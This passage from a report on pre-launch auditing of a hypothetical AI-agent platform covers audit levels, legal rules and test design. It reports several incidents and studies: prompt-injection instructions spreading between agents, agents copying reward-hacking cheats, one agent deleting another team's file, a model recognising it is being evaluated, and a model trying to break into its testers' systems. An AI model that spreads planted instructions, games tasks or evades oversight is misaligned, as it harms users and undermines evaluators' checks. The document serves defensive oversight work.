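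| AAL-2 | Months; deeper technical access, internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, with checks on hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues published the scheme in January 2026, when the two highest levels were not yet feasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 if investment began soon. METR's six days at OpenAI after the July attack were very short by these standards, although METR was investigating one incident rather than auditing the company.

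AAL-1 would be too weak for Concourse. At that level the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, but one of the main things a regulator needs to know is whether Concourse's stop function works. AAL-2 suits it better because the auditor gathers direct evidence and confirms that the tested system is the one the public will use. AAL-2 needs some adaptation because a platform that has not opened has few past incidents or decisions to examine, though the closed trial can supply some.

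Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000–600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more. A million dollars is about $333 for each of Concourse's expected operators. Smaller platforms could hardly afford that much, so a law could let them reduce the scope of an audit instead of its depth. For example, a discussion site where agents can't make payments wouldn't need payment tests.

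### Who may audit, and on what terms

The auditor should have no financial interest in Concourse. On a platform, the same rule should cover the model makers and the largest operators and publishers, because an unfavorable finding could shut out their products. This would be difficult because many AI experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from owning shares in the audited company and have other team members disclose theirs. They also note that people in other fields often see a threat to independence when one client provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees.

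Concourse's audit needs people who can test AI models, people who can break into computer systems and an economist who can recognize collusion. Few firms have all three skills, so a lead auditor could hire specialists but should remain responsible for the whole report.

Fees should not depend on the result, but even then an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues point to recurring problems in industries where companies choose their own auditors. A regulator could instead collect the fee from Concourse and appoint the auditor. Concourse should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, but it should not choose the tests or keep copies of them, since it could then prepare for them next time.

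### What existing audit rules cover

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains some of the most detailed rules on auditors, especially the licensed "independent verification organizations" that would assess very large developers. An applicant for a license would have to submit its methods for approval, demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, report its funding sources, and check its staff for conflicts of interest. Once licensed, it would report on a developer at least every six months, describe any limits on its access, and issue a supplement within seven days of determining that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds.

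A verification organization could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It would keep the license if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives auditors a strong reason to report the problems they find.

The bill's protection from lawsuits is harder to defend. A licensed organization could be sued over a catastrophe only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Brundage and colleagues agree that fear of lawsuits may keep auditors away from the riskiest systems, but they would protect only auditors who follow best practices.

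| Rules | What the auditor examines | When | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act verification | A very large developer's safety practices | Continuously, with reports at least every six months | From the whole AI industry |
| EU conformity assessment | One high-risk AI system | Before it reaches the market | None where providers assess themselves; outside bodies must be independent of the provider and its competitors |
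| EU Code of Practice | One model with systemic risk | Mainly before release | Qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Digital Services Act audit | A very large online platform | Yearly, after designation | Auditors may not also advise the platform on the matters they audit |

The verification rules would not apply to Concourse, which trains no models. Even for a developer, they don't guarantee an assessment before launch, because the first assessment could come a year after the government licenses an organization with room for a new client.

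EU conformity assessment has better timing, since a provider must complete it before putting a high-risk system on the market. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself. Outside organizations called notified bodies examine some biometric systems and many regulated products, such as medical devices. If an operator offered a hiring agent through Concourse, the agent would need an assessment, but the message system connecting it to other agents would not.

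The Code of Practice calls for outside review more often, but only for models. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risks, developers that sign the Code must have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. A developer is exempt if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find an evaluator despite reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get access to the model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. According to *AI Act Documents*, the Code also calls for outside security reviews when a developer lacks the expertise. But the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) states that it is relevant only to providers of models, "and not AI systems". Evaluators could therefore examine several of Concourse's 12 models under the Code without anyone testing how agents built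 on them behave together.

Only the Digital Services Act audits cover a platform as a whole. Auditors have access to its data, staff, premises and test environments, choose their samples without interference, and can run tests in simulated environments. They must reach a "high but not absolute" level of assurance. But the first audit period begins four months after the Commission notifies the platform of its designation, and the report may take another year. Concourse is far too small to be designated, so it could open and fill with agents without ever having an audit.

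The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact, and auditors later check whether they did. A law on agent platforms could adopt the same rules on auditors' access and evidence but require the auditor's report before the platform admits its first agents.

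## Running the tests and deciding whether the platform may open

Once Concourse and the auditor agree on scope and access, the auditor has to find out what happens when thousands of agents interact on the site. Six tests cover the harms on the auditor's list. They start with single agents, because a fault in a basic part such as the login system would make every later result unreliable.

The auditor needs a sealed copy of the frozen version, with invented customers, addresses and money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, paused its riskiest hacking tests in 2026 after agents under test took sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its work after tightening limits on internet access, monitoring tests as they ran and reassessing how it designed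 them. In a separate case, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. Concourse's auditor should therefore make sure agents can complete every task honestly, and should connect them only to mock shops, banks and clinics.

The auditor can build most of the test agents, but these may not behave like real operators' agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests an organization can test against plausible agents it builds itself, such as copies of its own agents, but considers joint tests with the other organizations more valid. Concourse could invite 100 of its expected operators to bring their agents to the final runs.

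### Connections and planted instructions

The connection tests resemble the conformance tests that trading venues require. The auditor tests one agent at a time, using each of the 12 base models. Each agent logs in, finds a shop, buys a kettle, cancels the order and reconnects after losing its connection halfway through a payment. The auditor also has each agent try to break rules, for example by contacting a 21st agent or paying more than €500 without its operator's approval, and checks whether Concourse refused and recorded each attempt. These limits are ordinary software and should work every time, so the platform fails if even one forbidden action succeeds, or if the shop charges twice for the same kettle.

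One agent should also send 30 contact requests at the same time. A badly written limit checks every request against the same outdated count and lets all 30 through. Sending the requests more slowly would not reveal this error.

For the spread test, the auditor plants a harmless instruction, such as adding the words "blue teapot" to a shop's profile and asking other agents to do the same. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tracked instructions from agent to agent in a similar way. They gave an instruction to one agent and had it meet several fresh ones. Those that adopted the instruction then met the next fresh group, and so on, keeping no memory of earlier conversations except what they had saved in files. Concourse's auditor would measure the share of recipients that both adopt the instruction and try to pass it on. The platform fails if the auditor can't show that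 this share is below 5%, the point at which an agent with 20 contacts causes one new case on average.

How well an instruction spreads depends partly on its wording. Papadopoulos and colleagues used an automated search that repeatedly rewrote instructions and kept those that spread best, but instructions that spread well in one network often did badly in another. On a local copy of Moltbook, they found none that spread well through posts alone. The auditor therefore has to run such a search on Concourse's own message system, since one failed attempt is weak evidence that instructions can't spread there. Harmless instructions generally spread more easily than harmful ones in these experiments, so testing with "blue teapot" will probably overstate the danger from a request for home addresses, which is safer than understating it.

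The test also has to run over several sessions, because some threats build up across them. Chu found no benchmark for such threats, so the auditor will have to design one. Instructions can also travel between agents that never exchange messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an attack in which an assistant reads a poisoned document, remembers the instruction and writes it into the next document, which another person's assistant then reads. In larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack reached 60–80% of the agents, in chains of up to eight steps. The main experiments relied on an outside server that restored the full instruction each time, so limits on outside connections would have made the attack harder. On Concourse, the auditor should plant instructions in invoices and product sheets as well as messages.

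### Prices, sudden load and false identities

In the price test, the auditor sets the sellers' costs and so knows roughly what the kettle would cost under competition. Suppose that price is €50, and a seller without competitors would charge €60. The agents of five sellers trade with buyers' agents for several hundred rounds, and can message each other in half of the runs. If the price settles at €57, it is 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The auditor then makes one seller cut its price. If the others undercut that seller for a while and all of them later return to €57, they are probably punishing the cut, which is stronger evidence of collusion than a high price alone.

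The auditor could fail a platform where the price ends more than 30% of the way to the monopoly price in most runs, or stays below the sellers' costs. The 30% threshold is a judgment. A few hundred rounds may also be too few, because agents could take months to learn to keep prices high.

The load test sends the site twice its expected peak traffic, a multiple taken from European trading rules. The auditor then has 200 agents buy heaters and compares the orders that follow with those in a run without those purchases. In the earlier example of a buying rush, each purchase caused three more. The platform fails if each purchase causes more than one other on average and no limit stops the rush. It also fails if agents send a mock clinic's website more requests than Concourse allows for any outside service.

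In the identity test, security specialists try to pass as other people. They copy an agent's access token to another computer, register one person as 50 operators and bring a suspended agent back under a new name. No registration system stops everybody, so they record how much time and money each success takes. The platform fails the test if a stolen token works on another computer or a suspended agent can return within a day for a few euros.

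### A suspension drill

The auditor holds the last test at night, without warning the staff on duty. While 500 agents are working, some of them in the middle of a payment, the auditor reports that 50 are passing on a harmful instruction. The auditor then measures how long staff take to act, when the last of the 50 agents stops, and how many of those agents' actions Concourse can undo. The platform fails if a suspended agent sends another message or payment, or if staff take more than 15 minutes to decide what to do.

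A short delay can greatly increase the number of agents affected. Suppose 100 agents have accepted an instruction, and each new case leads on average to 1.2 more within ten minutes. The total reaches 220 after ten minutes and about 1,290 after an hour.

Concourse can refund a payment or cancel an order, but it can't undo the disclosure of a home address to a stranger. The auditor should list the actions that nobody can undo, so that Concourse can delay them or require approval. Staff should also delete malicious messages instead of just labeling them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), teams of agents shared a record of each other's programming work. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but the cheats stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw one then cheated too.

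### How many trials the spread test needs

In one trial, an agent sends the planted instruction to one fresh agent. Suppose that, for a given pair of models, the true acceptance rate is 4%, and the auditor wants to show that it is below 5%. At 95% confidence, a pair whose true rate is 5% has only a 5% chance of passing by luck. With 80% power, a pair whose true rate is 4% has an 80% chance of passing. The usual approximation for the number of independent trials is:

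n = [1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)]² ÷ (0.05 − 0.04)²

1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for 95% and 80%. The bracket comes to 0.3585 + 0.1650 = 0.5235. Its square is 0.274, and dividing by 0.0001 gives about 2,740 trials. The pair passes if no more than 118 recipients accept. The auditor would expect about 110 acceptances at a true rate of 4% and 137 at 5%.

The number is large because the gap between 4% and 5% is small. Other tests of agents have the same problem. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, would need between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to reliably detect the small differences expected between the forecasters and the market consensus.

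Each pair of models also needs testing in both directions, because a model may write persuasive messages and still be hard to persuade. With 12 senders and 12 recipients, there are 144 ordered pairs, including each model with itself. At 2,740 trials per pair, that makes 394,560 trials. Some results would still be wrong. If every pair had a true rate of 5%, about seven would pass by chance, and if the true rate were 4%, about 29 would fail.

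Longer trials cost more. A short exchange between two agents might cost 50 cents. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) estimates about $5,200 for 675 runs of computer games and some related programming, or $7.70 a run.

| Plan | Trials | Cost at $0.50 each | Cost at $7.70 each | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every ordered pair | 394,560 | $197,000 | $3.0 million | Trials are independent |
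| Try every pair 200 times, then fully test the ten worst | 56,200 | $28,000 | $433,000 | The short trials find the worst pairs |
| Combine results for each recipient model | 32,880 | $16,000 | $253,000 | It doesn't matter which model wrote the message |
| Combine everything in one test | 2,740 | $1,400 | $21,000 | The mix of models stays the same after launch |
| Test every pair, but allow only 10 contacts | About 17,400 | $8,700 | $134,000 | Concourse keeps the lower limit |

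Starting with a short run of trials on each pair works well if a few pairs are much worse than the rest. In 200 trials, a pair with a true rate of 15% would produce about 30 acceptances, and one with a rate of 4% about eight. But a pair with a rate of 5% would produce about ten, which is too close to eight to tell the two pairs apart.

Combining results by recipient is riskier. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the researchers in only 11 of 84. The experiment compared agent writers with human writers, not one model with another, but it suggests that the writer can matter a great deal.

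A single combined test can miss one weak model. Suppose 90% of agents accept the instruction 3% of the time, and the other 10%, which run the weak model, accept it 15% of the time. The average is 4.2%, and the instruction stops spreading. If the weak model's share doubles after launch, the average rises to 5.4% and the instruction can spread.

With a limit of 10 contacts, the tipping point rises to 10%. The gap widens from one percentage point to six, so each pair needs only about 120 trials. Concourse may therefore find it easier to change the platform than to prove that a riskier version is safe, but each buyer's agent could then compare fewer shops.

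All these plans need independent trials, so each recipient must start with an empty memory and run without seeing the others. In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did after seeing that a teammate's cheat had succeeded. If the auditor tested agents in groups of 20 and results within each group were correlated at just 0.1, it would need about 7,900 trials per pair instead of 2,740 for the same precision.

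Testing agents in isolation doesn't measure how the acceptance rate changes once an instruction is popular. The auditor should therefore also release the instruction in ten separate populations of 1,000 agents and count how many agents it reaches. In a similar experiment by Vaid with 12 networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second programming problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. A single planted instruction may therefore give a misleading result, so the auditor should try several.

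### Why results can look too good

An attacker's agents may use more tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) than the auditor's. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With a limit of 50 million, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take about 14 hours. In an identity test with a low token limit, agents might fail to break in only because they ran out of tokens. The auditor should raise the limit for the most serious attacks until the agents' results stop improving, and state the limit used for each of the other attacks.

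Agents may also behave better because they suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the closed trial with invited agents, the auditor can make planted messages harder to recognize by hiding them among ordinary traffic.

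Missed cases would also make the platform look safer than it is. AISI and NIST both caution that their automated tools for finding cheating in agents' records can miss some of it. If the auditor's tool missed one acceptance in five, a true rate of 5% would look like 4%, and a pair that should fail would have an 80% chance of passing. Human reviewers should therefore check a random sample of the apparent refusals.

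Good results in one simulation may not carry over to another. Microsoft Research found Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly immune to malicious instructions in its Magentic Marketplace simulation. In larger networks, however, even GPT-5 struggled, and single malicious messages spread. The comparison is imperfect because it involves different models.

The choice of models matters most on a platform that any model can join. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Some of this cheating hurts other people. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent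 that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Cheating on a task is different from obeying a stranger's message, but suppose the rates at which models accepted the instruction varied just as widely. If 93% of agents on Concourse used a model that accepted it 0.8% of the time, and the other 7% used one that accepted it 62.8% of the time, the average would pass 5% and the instruction could spread. An audit of the 12 expected models would then be weak evidence about a platform that admitted a thirteenth without testing it.

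### Refuse, open in stages or open

The law should state in advance which results lead to which decision, because Concourse will press for a quick launch once it has paid for the audit. The auditor should report the results, and the regulator should apply the rule.

| Decision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Refuse | A forbidden action succeeds, suspended agents keep acting, someone can alter records unnoticed, or the instruction spreads even at the lowest contact limit Concourse will accept |
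| Open in stages | These controls work, but a result is inconclusive, sellers' agents collude, or a model maker has refused access |
| Open | Every test passes for the full range of populations in the audit, and results from real use agree with the simulations |

A refusal needn't be final, since Concourse can fix the fault and repeat the test. If sellers' agents collude only when they can message each other, Concourse could open with messaging between sellers disabled.

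Most new platforms should open in stages, even after good test results. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) concludes that testing before deployment is not enough for confident predictions, and recommends moving from simulations to sealed tests and then to small pilots. Opening fully at once suits a platform that already has a record of real use, such as one returning for a second audit.

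| Stage | Most agents | Contacts per agent | Acceptance rate at which an instruction can spread | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 10 | 10% | Up to €50, each with the operator's approval |
| 2 | 15,000 | 15 | 6.7% | Up to €200 without approval |
| 3 | 50,000 | 20 | 5% | Up to €500 without approval |

The limits in this example match the uncertainty in the tests. If the auditor can only show that the acceptance rate is between 4% and 6%, stages 1 and 2 are below the tipping point even at 6%, but stage 3 has to wait for better evidence. Concourse could move to the next stage after 60 days without a serious incident, as long as new planted messages spread no further than the tests predicted.

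*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* advises investigating any disagreement between the results of one stage and the next. It also warns that close human supervision in a pilot can hide problems in how agents coordinate. Before stage 2, Concourse should therefore let a few hundred agents make small payments without approval. The earlier tests are still needed, because a field trial can't reconstruct a software timing fault that nobody logged (*AI Sandboxes*, 2026).

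Concourse should not advertise a pass as proof that its agents are safe. The result covers only the frozen version and the tested models, up to the final stage's cap of 50,000 agents. An attacker might also find a more persuasive instruction than the auditor did. Even a large test can miss rare failures. If none of 2,740 test payments goes to the wrong account, the true rate could still be about one in 900.

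### When the platform needs a new audit

Any of these events should trigger a new audit of the parts it affects:

- a new base model, or a new version of an existing one;
- a change to the protocol or message system;
- growth past the cap on agents, or past the cap on the share that use one model;
- a higher contact limit, or a new permission such as taking out loans;
- a serious incident that the tests did not predict.

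The whole audit should also expire after a year, because small changes can add up, as ESMA warns about trading algorithms. Concourse should be able to fix a dangerous security flaw at once and have the auditor check the fix afterwards. Otherwise the rule would give Concourse a reason to leave the flaw in place.

A thirteenth base model would add 25 ordered pairs, or 68,500 trials at the full sample size. The results for the other 144 pairs would still be valid. A new message system could change how every model responds, so the auditor would have to repeat the whole spread test.

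Concourse could look for unannounced model updates by sending agents on each model 200 planted messages a week. Agents would accept about eight of them at an acceptance rate of 4%, and about 20 at a rate of 10%. If 15 acceptances set off an alarm, Concourse would catch about nine in ten jumps from 4% to 10% within a week, and each model would set off a false alarm in fewer than 2% of weeks.

### Time and cost

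Suppose six specialists spend 12 weeks on the tests and the report, and four more on repairs and repeat tests, at $10,000 per person per week. Their work costs $960,000. The plan that fully tests the ten worst pairs adds $28,000 at 50 cents a trial, and the other simulations might add $50,000. The total of about $1.04 million is close to Brundage and colleagues' minimum for an AAL-2 audit.

Computing time would not be the main constraint. If 200 trials run at once and each takes two minutes, all 394,560 would finish in about 66 hours. At 50 cents a trial, testing every pair would add about $169,000, which may be worth paying to avoid guessing which pairs are worst. At $7.70 a trial, it would add about $2.6 million, which few platforms could justify.

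Repeat audits could cost more than the original one. A new version of one model affects 23 of the 144 pairs, so a full check takes about 63,000 trials, or $32,000 at 50 cents each. If three specialists also spend three weeks on it, the total is about $122,000. With 12 models each updated twice a year, Concourse would pay about $2.9 million a year. It could reduce the bill by admitting fewer models or keeping the limit at 10 contacts, which would cut each check to about 2,800 trials and leave the specialists far less to review.
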